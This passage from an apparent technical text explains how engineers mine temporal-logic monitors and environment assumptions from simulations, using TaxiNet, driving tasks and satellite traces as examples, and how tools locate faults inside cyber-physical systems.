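A monitor checks the true distance against the written property. The distance falls below 5 metres at second 6, so the program labels the run "failed". The program then deletes the true-distance column, because the car can't measure it on the road. If warnings must come two seconds before a failure, it also deletes the last two rows. This leaves four seconds of speed and rain readings with the label "failed". After processing every run this way, the program looks for a rule that separates the failed runs from the others.

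Engineers have to choose which columns of the simulation data to keep. For TaxiNet, Boeing's system for taxiing aircraft, Torfah and colleagues advise against including the camera images and the neural network's output, because the monitor is meant to check that network. The program can also compute new columns, such as the recent change in heading.

An analyst can cut long runs into short windows and label each window by what happens shortly afterwards. This keeps the rule from depending on how the simulation began. But windows from the same run are not independent.

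After the deletions, a failed run and a safe run may look identical, which is another instance of the observability problem. Torfah and colleagues therefore accept some missed failures and some false alarms, but penalize missed failures more heavily.

### Where TaxiNet failed

Boeing developed TaxiNet for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

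Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for failures in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers in the team which images it had used for training, so they could not guess the gaps in advance. They varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, they relaxed the requirement to

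F[0,10] G (e ≤ 1.5)

where e is the distance from the centreline in metres. In words, the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

TaxiNet met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness of the runs against each condition. TaxiNet failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off near 1,450 metres, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

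The effect of clouds was harder to explain because it depended on the time of day. At 8 in the morning, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 in the afternoon it did worse under the clear sky. A rule based on clouds alone would average these opposite effects and might show no difference. A decision tree can split the runs by time first and then by cloud cover.

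### A monitor for TaxiNet

Torfah and colleagues used 500 simulations to learn such a tree. They set the limit at 2.5 metres. To ignore brief violations, they counted a moment as safe if the property held in at least 8 of the 10 time steps that began 5 steps later. They also weighted the errors so that the tree gave more false alarms but missed fewer of the situations in which the aircraft left the runway.

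Their first monitor received only conditions fixed at the start of a run: the weather, the time of day, and the aircraft's initial position and angle. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations, often near the markings 1,000 feet (about 305 metres) down the runway. A long stretch of black skid marks covered the white centreline there. The monitor had no information about skid marks, so no amount of extra data would have let it recognize this danger.

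A second monitor also received data on skid marks from the last ten time steps. After ten steps on a marked stretch, it raised an alarm, and a backup controller steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended. The backup was a simple program standing in for a human pilot, so the simulation did not test whether a real pilot could take over that quickly. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the monitors with example runs but do not report how many false alarms or missed violations there were.

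In earlier work, Fremont and colleagues at first varied the position and appearance of a skid mark on the runway, but stopped because this had almost no effect on TaxiNet. Torfah and colleagues suggest that the system can recover from a small patch of skid marks but not from a long stretch, which would make the two results compatible. A condition that seems harmless over the range tested can still be dangerous outside it.

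### Mining a formula when failures are rare

TaxiNet failed in almost half of the random runs, which gave the learning program plenty of failures to learn from. Nesterini and colleagues studied rarer failures in two simulated driving tasks. For each task, they used 2,000 runs to learn a monitor and 400 to test it, and they removed the last 100 simulation steps of every run.

In the lead-follower task, a car uses a camera to follow a black car and must stay 5 to 15 metres behind it. A box of random colour stands at a random place beside the road, and a dark box can mislead the camera software. About 15% of the runs were unsafe. In the traffic-cone task, a car must change lanes to avoid hitting three cones in front of a broken-down vehicle. About 5% of those runs were unsafe.

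The miner searches through formulas with simulated annealing, the method from the previous section. It picks a random template, fills in the best numbers it can find and scores the resulting formula, with lower scores being better. It then replaces a random part of the template, fills in new numbers and compares the scores. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a formula whose score is higher by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the search. With Δ = 0.5, the probability is 61% at T = 1 but only 0.7% at T = 0.1, so the miner explores widely at first and makes mostly improvements later. It tries at most 50 changes, and a formula may contain at most seven operators and predicates.

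The choice of cost matters most. Counting errors would again favour a formula that accepts every run. With 15% of runs unsafe, it is wrong 15% of the time, while a formula that misjudges a fifth of each group is wrong 20% of the time. Nesterini and colleagues instead compute a cost for safe runs and a cost for unsafe runs, and add them. Each cost has three parts:

- the share of that group the formula misjudges
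- half the average size of the robustness in the misjudged runs, which penalizes errors made by a wide margin
- an extra 2 if the formula misjudges more than 70% of the group

The formula that accepts everything now has a cost of at least 3 because it misclassifies all the unsafe runs. The other formula has a cost of at most 1.4. Its shares add up to 0.4, and its robustness terms add up to at most 1 because all signals are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

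The final monitor combines ten formulas, each mined from a different set of 200 runs. Nesterini and colleagues tested two ways of combining them. One adds up the robustness values and predicts failure if the sum is negative. If three formulas gave 0.02, 0.03 and −0.40, a majority vote would predict a safe run, but the sum is −0.35, so this method predicts failure. The other uses the prediction of the formula whose robustness has the largest absolute value. The table compares the two methods with three earlier ones, using averages over ten repetitions.

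| Method | Lead-follower: accuracy | Alarms that were right | Unsafe runs detected | Traffic cones: accuracy | Alarms that were right | Unsafe runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten formulas, sum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| ten formulas, largest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| vote of decision trees | 0.83 | no correct alarms | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
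| decision tree of STL formulas | 0.83 | no correct alarms | 0.00 | 0.94 | no correct alarms | 0.00 |
| enumeration of STL formulas | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

In the lead-follower task, the new monitor detected about 53 of the 69 unsafe test runs. Two of the earlier methods classified every run as safe and still reached an accuracy of 0.83, because 331 of the 400 runs were safe. Nesterini and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods did poorly because they minimize the unweighted number of errors. If so, the results reflect how errors were weighted more than the type of rule, and a decision tree with weighted errors, like the one for TaxiNet, might have done much better.

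The accuracy and precision reported for the traffic-cone monitor appear to conflict. An accuracy of 0.93 means about 28 errors in 400 runs. Only about one of these can be a missed violation, so about 27 must be false alarms. The monitor detected about 23 unsafe runs, so fewer than half of its alarms would be right, but the table gives 81%. Both figures can be correct if most of the ten repetitions produced almost no false alarms and one or two produced very many. An engineer who trains the monitor once could get a version with many false alarms, so it needs testing on new runs before use.

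Training took 16 hours for the lead-follower monitor and 1.3 hours for the traffic-cone monitor, whose simulated runs were much shorter. The vote of decision trees took about an hour to train for the lead-follower case and about eight minutes for the traffic-cone case. These times matter little in operation, because checking a finished formula is fast.

The summed monitor's results stayed similar when Nesterini and colleagues made it warn earlier by removing 150 steps instead of 100. With only 50 steps removed, it predicted the traffic-cone runs perfectly, but they suspect that this would leave too little time to avoid a crash.

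### How rarity changes the value of an alarm

In the lead-follower test, 95% of alarms were correct, but this figure depends on what share of the runs were unsafe. If the 53 correct alarms were 95% of all alarms, there were about 2.8 false alarms, or about 0.8% of the 331 safe runs. The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to 10,000 runs in which failures are less common.

| Unsafe runs in 10,000 | Detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
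|---|---|---|---|
| 1,725 (as in the test) | 1,325 | 70 | 95% |
| 100 | 77 | 83 | 48% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 84 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 84 | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but if only one run in 10,000 is unsafe, about 99 of 100 alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could give a false alarm in only about one of every 13,000 safe runs. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 39,000 safe runs without a false alarm.

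The 0.8% is uncertain because it rests on about three false alarms. If we treat the data as a single test with three false alarms, they fit any long-run rate between about 0.2% and 2.6%. The share of correct alarms in the last row would be about 4% at the lowest of these rates and about 0.3% at the highest. The calculation also assumes that only the number of failures changes. If dark boxes are rarer on real roads than in the simulation, for instance, false alarms may be rarer too.

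The 84 false alarms may be acceptable if the car only slows down a little after each alarm, since the alarms also catch three quarters of the failures. False alarms would be harder to accept if the car made an emergency stop each time, because each stop could cause an accident.

Nesterini and colleagues also varied the share of unsafe runs in the training data, down to 5% in the lead-follower task and 2.5% in the traffic-cone task. The results stayed stable, so their miner still works when failures are moderately rare. But if only one run in 10,000 fails, collecting about 300 failures, as many as their lead-follower training set contained, would take three million random simulations. Engineers will therefore usually oversample dangerous situations for training, and then have to recalculate what share of alarms would be correct at the failure rate expected on the road.

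A false-alarm rate per run also doesn't show what happens if a monitor checks its rule continuously. One of the mined lead-follower formulas was

F[321,∞) G (black pixels < 37.6)

The rule is that, from some moment after step 321, the number of black pixels in the camera image stays below 37.6. In a finite recording, this is equivalent to the count being below 37.6 in the last frame, because that frame can itself be the moment from which the count stays low. For runs longer than 321 steps, the rule is therefore a threshold on a single image, the last in the recording, taken 100 steps before the end of the run.

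The example formula from the traffic-cone task also reduces to a threshold on the last remaining frame. The second-largest object the car's software has detected must be at least a certain size in the image. Nesterini and colleagues think unsafe runs violate the formula because the car has not yet recognized all three cones.

In the test, the monitor checked each run once, at a point chosen by counting back from the end. When a car is on the road, the end of its run isn't known in advance, so its monitor has to check repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely.

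### Assumptions that are meant to guarantee success

A monitor that is usually right can be useful, but engineers sometimes need a stronger rule, such as when they want to build a component into a larger system and state exactly which inputs it can handle. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) defines an environment assumption as a formula about the inputs such that every input satisfying it leads to an acceptable output. For example, if a component delays its input by one second and its output must be positive from second 1 to second 100, the input must be positive from second 0 to second 99.

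The learning program samples random inputs, simulates the component and labels each input as good or bad. It then tries formula templates in order of length, using a decision tree to choose the numbers in them, until a formula separates the two groups well. Next, a falsification program searches for an input that satisfies the formula but produces an unacceptable output. If it finds one, the learning program adds that input to the bad ones and learns again.

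A test with a known answer shows that the falsification step corrects only one kind of mistake. Mohammadinejad and colleagues built a component with two inputs whose output becomes too large if the second input falls below zero within 3 seconds after the first does. The correct assumption is therefore that the second input stays non-negative for 3 seconds after the first becomes negative. The program mined 5 seconds instead, with 100% accuracy on both training and test data. The researchers suspect that the training data had no example with a gap between 3 and 5 seconds.

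The falsification program could not have found this mistake because it searches only inputs that satisfy the mined assumption. An input with a gap of 4 seconds is harmless but violates that assumption, so the program never tries it. The loop can detect when an assumption permits too much but not when it forbids too much. Forbidding too much is the safer error, but an engineer who relied on the 5-second limit would restrict the component needlessly.

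The program produced results faster on two vehicle models. In a model of an automatic transmission, the engine had to stay at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the vehicle at or below 120 miles per hour. The program found that the throttle must stay below about 40.4 during the second half of the run. The search took 28 seconds, and the rule classified 98% of 300 test inputs correctly. For a fuel controller, the program found that the throttle must stay below about 61.2. This rule matched what engineers already knew, that above a certain throttle angle the controller switches to a mode that allows a different mixture of air and fuel.

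A falsification program can miss a counterexample, so EPIcuRus, a tool that Gaaloul and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a stronger check. It generates tests, learns an assumption from them and passes the assumption to a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for all behaviours of a model. A successful proof covers only the model, so it may not hold for the real machine where the two differ.

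*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) extends EPIcuRus to conditions that combine several signals by arithmetic, and evaluates the extension on an industrial microsatellite case. Engineers often need such conditions. In the braking example from the previous section, with a starting gap of g metres and a lead car that brakes at b metres per second squared, the car keeps its distance if g + 50/b ≥ 25. A formula with arithmetic can state this condition exactly, but a decision tree that compares one signal at a time with a threshold can only approximate its curved boundary in steps.

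### Searching for failures that a monitor misses

The falsification step above searches for mistakes in a rule instead of failures of the vehicle. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) applies the same idea to a monitor that predicts collisions with a small neural network instead of a formula. The network uses the messages exchanged by the perception, prediction, planning and control software to estimate whether the car will collide within three seconds.

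The search program starts with a monitor trained on six hours of random simulations. For each simulated run, it computes the average difference between the monitor's prediction and what happened. It then generates new runs. Most are similar to earlier runs where the monitor's errors were large or varied a lot, and the rest are random. After every 20 new runs, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

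A search for collisions, by contrast, keeps producing crashes that the monitor may already predict well. Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches and random sampling, using Baidu's driving software Apollo in the simulator CARLA. Unlike LawBreaker's tests of Apollo, theirs included the perception software. They tested Apollo on a highway where other cars cut in and at an intersection without a protected turn, and gave each method six additional hours of simulation.

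The table gives the share of dangerous frames (those within three seconds of a collision) that the monitor detected. The columns for missed frames include only dangerous frames that the initial monitor had not detected. Cheng and colleagues set each monitor's alarm threshold with a target of false alarms in 5% of safe frames.

| Additional runs | Highway: all | Highway: missed | Intersection: all | Intersection: missed |
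|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.9% | 0% | 64.8% | 0% |
| random | 42.6% | 13.5% | 69.5% | 38.8% |
| search for collisions | 39.9% | 12.9% | 65.8% | 30.2% |
| search for the monitor's errors | 56.4% | 31.2% | 75.0% | 47.9% |

The zeros in the first row follow from how Cheng and colleagues selected the missed frames, so the gain over random sampling is the fairer measure. On the highway, the search for errors found more than twice as many of these frames as random sampling did, and more random data lowered the overall detection rate. The results hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues applied the search to a simpler monitor, which flags messages that look unusual. As with the skid marks, new examples help only if the monitor can represent what they have in common.

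In the highway tests, repeated checks also produced many false alarms. The initial monitor raised at least one alarm in all 25 runs that ended in a collision, but only 37.3% of the runs with an alarm ended in a collision. It must therefore also have raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe runs. Each run has hundreds of frames, so a false-alarm rate of a few per cent per frame becomes 84% per run. Requiring three alarming frames in a row only reduced the number of safe runs with an alarm to 39.

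Collisions were also far more common in the test runs than in normal traffic. A third of the highway runs and three quarters of the intersection runs ended in one. On ordinary roads, almost all of the monitor's alarms would be false unless engineers set its threshold much higher, and then it would miss more collisions.

### From predicting a failure to explaining it

A rule can predict failures without identifying their cause. The first TaxiNet monitor predicted failures on clear afternoons, but the time of day can't directly move an aircraft off the centreline, so the cause must be something else that occurs on clear afternoons.

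This problem is smaller in simulation than in data from the road. If a program draws each condition at random and independently of the others, a condition associated with more failures must also cause them, unless the association is due to chance. The draw works like random assignment in a medical trial. But changing the time of day in X-Plane changes several things at once, including the brightness, the sun's position and the shadows, so the random draw can show that at least one of them causes failures but not which.

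Fremont and colleagues first ruled out brightness as the explanation because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time. When they compared images, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds. They then simulated clear days from a fixed starting position, with X-Plane's shadows switched on and off. TaxiNet's performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon when shadows were on, and the fluctuations disappeared when they were off.

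This is good evidence that the shadow was a cause in the simulator, since nothing else differed between the two sets of runs. It also gives a better rule for a monitor, which is to check the image for a shadow instead of checking the time. That rule would still work if the aircraft taxied in the opposite direction, where its shadow would fall on the other side of the camera's view at the same hour. A monitor that warns "between noon and 6 p.m." could then raise false alarms in the afternoon and miss failures in the morning.

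To find which component caused the failures, the team repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the aircraft's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft satisfied the property every time, so the controller worked when its inputs were accurate, and the network's errors had caused the failures.

The retraining results are weaker evidence about the cause. Fremont and colleagues trained new versions of the network on as many images as Boeing had used.

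| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| evenly spread mix of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| more images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

After retraining on the random mix, TaxiNet performed equally well at all times of day. Torfah and colleagues say the new images came from the times and weather in which the shadow caused trouble, but according to Fremont and colleagues, the images covered the whole day and all types of weather. The retraining therefore changed far more than the number of shadows, and the improvement alone could not show that shadows had been the problem.

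A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee a successful repair. A search showed that the failures of the network trained on the random mix were concentrated around the runway intersection. When Fremont and colleagues continued that network's training with 20% more images, all from the intersection, the share of successful runs fell from 82% to 73%. Adding the same number of images from the ordinary mix instead raised the share to 85%. The last network in the table rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still strayed several metres there and did worse than the other new networks on the rest of the runway.

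The black-pixel rule of Nesterini and colleagues is further from a cause, because the number of black pixels results from what the car does during a run and is not set at the start. A dark box may mislead the camera software into steering the car towards it. The car may also drift towards the box for some other reason, and the black area then grows as the box gets closer. Or the car may come too close to the black car ahead. All three would violate the rule, but the dark colour is part of the cause only in the first. Nesterini and colleagues interpret the rule as a warning against getting too close to a black object, which fits all three cases.

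If the dark colour misleads the software, training it on more images of dark objects might help. If the car drifts for another reason, it will also hit white boxes, and the rule will not predict those collisions. Nesterini and colleagues report no test that would separate these explanations, but their simulations already contain the data for one. Because the program chose the box's colour at random, comparing the failure rates for dark and pale boxes would show whether colour matters. If it does, engineers could repeat the failed runs with a white box and everything else unchanged, as Fremont and colleagues did with the shadows.

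## Locating the cause of a failure inside the system

To repair a vehicle rather than just avoid the conditions in which it fails, an engineer has to know which part failed. Programs that look for that part need signals from inside the system, such as each sensor's readings and each controller's current state.

### Why researchers plant faults

Programs that diagnose failures are hard to test on natural failures. If a program attributes a crash to the camera software, somebody has to investigate the crash independently to check this, and the investigation may be inconclusive. Researchers therefore often plant a fault, for example by making a simulated sensor fail two seconds into a run. They then know the correct answer and can check the diagnosis against it. They can also repeat the run without the fault. If the repeated run satisfies the property that the first run violated, the planted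 fault caused the violation.

*CPSDebug* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) uses planted faults to test a diagnosis program of the same name. The program works on models built in Simulink, a graphical tool in which engineers design control systems as blocks connected by signals. The main example is a model of a system that controls an aircraft's two elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down. Each elevator has two actuators, and a backup takes over if one fails. A single fault therefore doesn't make the system fail, so a good diagnosis may have to name two faults.

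The written property requires that whenever the pilot's command rises above a threshold, the elevator gets close to the commanded position within a set time and stays there for a set period. The researchers made the left inner actuator's position sensor fail at second 2 and the left outer actuator's at second 4. (One passage of the paper reverses this order, but the results fit the order given here.) After second 4, the elevator stopped following the pilot's command.

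### From passing runs to a list of suspects

CPSDebug first runs about 150 tests with different pilot commands and logs 361 internal variables. A monitor sorts the runs into passing and failing ones.

The program then mines properties from the passing runs only. If two variables have a correlation above 0.99, it drops one of them, which left 121 variables in this case. It passes the rest, one block at a time, to two mining tools. Daikon fills in a fixed list of templates to find rules such as "this signal is never negative" or "this signal never exceeds that one". For variables that jump between a few named states, such as the gear of a transmission, Timed k-Tail builds a state machine with limits on how long each step may take. For the elevators, Daikon produced 96 rules and Timed k-Tail produced 20 state machines.

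In the last step, CPSDebug checks the failing run against the mined rules. It marks every signal that appears in a broken rule as a suspect and records when the rule was first broken.

| First violation | Suspects | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.99 s | 5 | position measurement, left inner actuator |
| 2.03 s | 9 | the controller and two blocks that collect positions and sensor failures |
| 3.99 to 4.00 s | 5 | position measurement, left outer actuator |

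CPSDebug groups suspects with similar times and marks them on the block diagram. An engineer who starts with the earliest group finds the inner sensor, then sees how its failure spread, and then finds the outer sensor. CPSDebug ranks suspects only by this order and doesn't score how likely each one is to be the cause. Other tools score suspects by comparing how often each component is active in failed and successful tests, but these scores don't show how a fault spreads.

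Ordering rule violations by time can put a harmless one first. Rules mined from 150 runs, like any tight rules, will sometimes reject harmless behaviour. If an unusual pilot command breaks such a rule at second 1, that violation tops the list of possible causes even though it did not cause the failure.

### How much four planted faults can show

Bartocci and colleagues tried four faults in two systems, the elevator control with 426 signals and an automatic transmission with 51.

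| Planted fault | Suspects from Daikon | Added by Timed k-Tail | Which tool found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| elevators: two position sensors fail | 17 | 15 | Daikon |
| elevators: low pressure in two hydraulic systems | 44 | 15 | Daikon |
| transmission: wrong condition for changing state | 1 | 2 | Timed k-Tail |
| transmission: wrong entry in the engine's look-up table | 4 | 2 | Daikon |

The paper's summary counts 17 suspects for the first fault, but its list of signals has 19. Daikon missed the incorrect condition because it affected only the timing of the transmission's state changes, and every value stayed within its normal range. Timed k-Tail had learned the usual durations and flagged the difference.

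A fault counts as found if the list of suspect signals includes an output of the block that contains the fault. A list of all 426 signals would also pass this test, so the hits are informative only because the lists are short. Seventeen signals picked at random would include a given signal 4% of the time.

Four hits out of four is a small sample. A program that finds only half of all faults would catch four randomly drawn faults one time in 16, and the researchers chose theirs by hand. They leave a systematic measurement of the success rate to future work.

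The transmission tests were harder in one respect, because all 100 runs, including the passing ones, came from the faulty model. The mining tools could therefore have learned effects of the fault as normal behaviour, but CPSDebug still found both faults.

CPSDebug can also report too many causes. If both left sensors and the right inner sensor fail, it reports all three, although the right elevator still works because its outer actuator has taken over. If redundancy hides a fault so that the system still satisfies the written property, there is no failing run for CPSDebug to analyze.

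### Explaining the trace itself

*Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, by Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues, describes TD-SB-TemPsy, a tool for engineers who have only a long trace and the verdict "violated". Its property language has built-in patterns for spikes, oscillations, overshoots and similar shapes, which would take long formulas to express in STL.

One example concerns a satellite's beta angle, the angle between its orbital plane and the direction of the sun. The property requires at least one spike lower than 90 degrees and shorter than half a second. A trace contains two spikes, both far higher than 90 degrees and lasting 1.8 and 4.2 seconds. The tool checks a catalogue of 34 possible causes of violation, in an order based on advice from the satellite's engineers, and stops at the first that applies. In this case it reports that every spike is too high and gives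 the height and time of the spike that came closest to the limit. Both spikes are also too long, but the tool stops before reporting this, so an engineer who corrects only the height will get a second violation.

For each entry in the catalogue, Boufaied and colleagues used a solver to prove that no trace can match the described cause and still satisfy the property. A reported cause is therefore always sufficient for the violation. The catalogue doesn't cover every possible cause, but users can add entries and check them in the same way.

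A tool that reports the first record to violate a property can save a lot of searching. In a test on an engine model, a signal had to stay below 0.007 between seconds 11 and 50. It exceeded the limit for less than 0.2 seconds, in 99 of about 23,650 records, and the excess is hard to see in a plot. The tool reported the first record over the limit, at 45.85 seconds with a value of 0.0070278.

The main test used 361 traces from a satellite in orbit and 98 properties. Boufaied and colleagues report that the tool finished within a minute for 83.66% of the pairs of a trace and a property it violated, and gave a diagnosis for 99.84% of those. These figures include 2,742 pairs with properties they had modified to test more of the catalogue. On the original data, the tool finished 12,051 of 14,940 pairs (80.66%) and gave a diagnosis for every pair it finished.

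Neither percentage measures whether a diagnosis was right or useful. The researchers checked traces from regular operation even against properties meant for the launch, so many violations had nothing to do with a fault in the satellite. About 37% of the individual explanations concerned the property's time window, often because it referred to a moment after the end of the trace. Such an explanation is correct but identifies nothing to repair. The researchers also built the catalogue around the same satellite, so it should cover the satellite's data well. Even with the modified properties and the engine model, the tests triggered only 17 of the 34 causes. The researchers did not plant any faults or ask engineers to use the results, but they plan to do a user study.

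### Giving each component its own property

Engineers can also write a property for each component and monitor them all. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024) do this with contracts, which state what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee when those assumptions hold.

Their system-level property is that the car never crashes into a vehicle ahead. They split it up as follows:

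- The car must brake whenever it is in danger, meaning that the true distance to the vehicle ahead is at most its braking distance plus one metre.
- Perception must place other vehicles in the correct lane, report a vehicle ahead as ahead, and not underestimate its position along the road by more than 2 metres.
- Control must brake whenever the positions reported by perception imply danger.
- The surroundings must obey physical laws, and other drivers must not cut in dangerously.

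A program proves, for a simplified model of the road, that no crash can happen if every part of the system meets its contract. After a simulated run, the pattern of broken contracts suggests where to look for the cause of a failure.

| Contract of the whole car | Contracts of its components | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| kept | at least one broken | a fault that did no harm this time, or a contract that is too strict |
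| broken | at least one broken | these components are suspects |
| broken | all kept | a mistake in the contracts or in the monitoring |

Goyal and colleagues tested InterFuser, a driving program based on neural networks, in 288 highway runs in the simulator CARLA, without planting any faults. The car crashed in 62 runs. Perception violated its contract in 169 runs and control in 127, often without a crash, so they examined only the last continuous period of danger before each crash.

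In 57 of these stretches the car failed to brake as required. The monitors traced the failure to perception alone in 5 cases, control alone in 1, and both in 51. Because this does little to help an engineer decide which to repair first, the researchers divided control into a planner, which must detect danger from the reported positions, and a decision component, which must brake once the planner has detected it. The monitors still implicated both parts in 41 of the 52 cases that involved control.

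The errors tended to occur when another vehicle was only partly in the car's lane. InterFuser may then plan a path past the vehicle, but the contract requires braking. Goyal and colleagues argue that the car should brake, though some violations may reflect a disagreement about how to drive rather than a malfunction.

In three crashes, every component had satisfied its contract. Another car had hit the tested car while changing lanes and dragged it along, and the monitoring software misclassified this as a frontal collision. The diagnosis in the table's last row, a mistake in the method, was therefore correct.

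A component that broke its contract before a crash did not necessarily cause the crash. The researchers count a crash as avoidable if the car could still have stopped in time at some moment in the final stretch, and only one of the 62 crashes met this criterion. The criterion is narrow because the stretch begins only when the car is within one metre of its braking distance, and the calculation treats the vehicle ahead as stationary. Earlier braking might have prevented more of the crashes. Repeating each run with perfect perception, as Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet, would test more directly whether the component was the cause.

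The contracts also do not cover a limit in InterFuser's design. InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres, and the monitor counts a vehicle as "ahead" only within that range. At 15 metres per second, the researchers' formula gives a braking distance of about 24 metres. A car at this speed is therefore already in danger when it detects a stationary vehicle, and no component contract can show that it should have braked sooner.

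### When two sensors disagree

A car on the road has no simulator to supply the true positions of obstacles, so it has to compare its sensors' readings with one another. If the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, reports three obstacles and the camera reports two, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

A third sensor helps locate the fault. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023) organize comparisons between sensors in a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the faults that could make it fail. Suppose a test comparing two sensors always passes if both are right, always fails if exactly one is wrong, and can pass or fail if both are wrong, since they may make the same mistake.

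| Faulty sensors | Lidar against camera | Camera against radar | Lidar against radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera | fails | fails | passes |
| lidar | fails | passes | fails |
| radar | passes | fails | fails |
| lidar and radar | fails | fails | passes or fails |

If the first two tests fail and the third passes, either the camera is wrong or the lidar and radar are wrong in the same way. One of the methods in the paper picks the smallest set of faults that explains the results, which here is a camera fault. This is correct if at most one sensor is faulty. In general, with N possible faults and tests of this kind, a program can be certain of the answer only if at most (N − 1)/2 faults occur together and there are enough tests. The limit is one fault for three sensors and zero for two.

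Another method uses past error rates to estimate which component is at fault. If the camera was wrong in 2% of past cases and the lidar in 0.5%, and the two fail independently, then a disagreement between them is about four times as likely to come from the camera as from the lidar, assuming the test detects both faults equally well. Engineers can get these error rates only from data in which someone has labeled the true faults.

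With marked data it is also possible to bound how often the diagnosis will be wrong. Antonante and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the general bound for mined rules. If a program makes m mistakes on average over n independent samples, then with probability 1 − δ its long-run average is at most

m + N √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The methods were tested on the obstacle detection of Baidu's Apollo, with four modules, 16 possible faults and 18 tests. For 16 faults and 1,000 samples, the bound on the long-run error is about 0.69 misjudged faults per sample above the average measured in testing, with 95% confidence. A program that misjudges 0.3 faults per sample in testing could therefore misjudge up to about one per sample in the long run.

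### Two faults that explain one violation

A diagnosis can be correct about every fault and still mislead. *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a room where one switch controls three lights. The property requires lights 1 and 2 to be lit whenever the switch is on. Each light can break, and if the switch breaks, all three lights go out.

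| Observed with the switch on | What must be broken | Faults relevant to the violation |
|---|---|---|
| only light 2 is lit | lights 1 and 3 | light 1 |
| only light 3 is lit | lights 1 and 2 | light 1 or light 2 |
| no light is lit | the switch or all three lights | the switch, light 1 or light 2 |

In the first row, light 3 is certainly broken, but the property doesn't involve it. Ordinary diagnosis searches for faults that fit all the observations, so it would list light 3 along with light 1. A recovery program might then waste time on light 3.

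The method filters out such faults by checking whether the violation would still have occurred without them. It starts with a set of faults that fits the observations and removes one, such as the fault in light 3. A working light 3 would contradict the observation that it is dark, so the method sets this observation aside. The remaining observations and the broken light 1 still imply a violation, so the fault in light 3 is irrelevant. If the method instead removes the fault in light 1, lights 1 and 2 are both lit and the violation disappears, so the fault in light 1 is relevant.

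In the last row, either a broken switch or a broken light 1 would explain the violation. Checking light 3 could decide between them, because the switch must be working if light 3 is lit.

Without it, the method lists both explanations, although one is far more likely than the other. If each part is broken 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that the switch is broken is 1 in 100. The probability that the switch works and all three lights are broken is about 1 in a million. Bozzano and colleagues list ranking explanations by likelihood as future work.

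Tests of the method used randomly chosen faults in models of household wiring and of an electrical system with three to five generators. The method removed irrelevant faults from 24–65% of the ordinary diagnoses for the houses and 76–80% of those for the generators. Preparing the calculation took up to 21 minutes, but each diagnosis then took at most 0.04 seconds, fast enough for use during operation. The tests measured speed and how many faults the definition of relevance removes, but not whether the shorter diagnoses lead to better repairs.

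So far the method handles only properties about a single moment, not those that use "always" or "eventually". It also assumes that an additional fault never restores the property. This assumption can fail. If one fault makes a car's sensor overestimate the gap by 2 metres and another makes the car keep 2 metres more distance than intended, the second fault cancels the first.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

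A planted fault usually has one location and one starting time. Natural faults can come and go, build up slowly or arise from the interaction between two components that each work as designed. A program that finds planted faults may therefore do worse on natural ones.

Bartocci and colleagues could argue that their faults varied widely, since they occurred in hardware, a table of numbers and the logic for changing state. The aircraft model also came with the mechanism that makes the sensors fail, which represents hardware problems and ageing. This makes the faults more plausible but doesn't show how often such faults occur in real aircraft.

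Goyal and colleagues tested software with its own natural faults, which avoids the objection to planted faults but means the correct diagnosis isn't known in advance. Antonante and colleagues didn't plant errors either. They ran Apollo in simulated situations designed to strain its perception and used the simulator to find out which obstacles were really there. They therefore know that the camera missed a car, but not why.

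### Faults that are missing from the model

If a power cut darkens the room, the method will identify the switch or the lights as the cause, because the model of the lights does not include power cuts. Nothing in the result will show the mistake.

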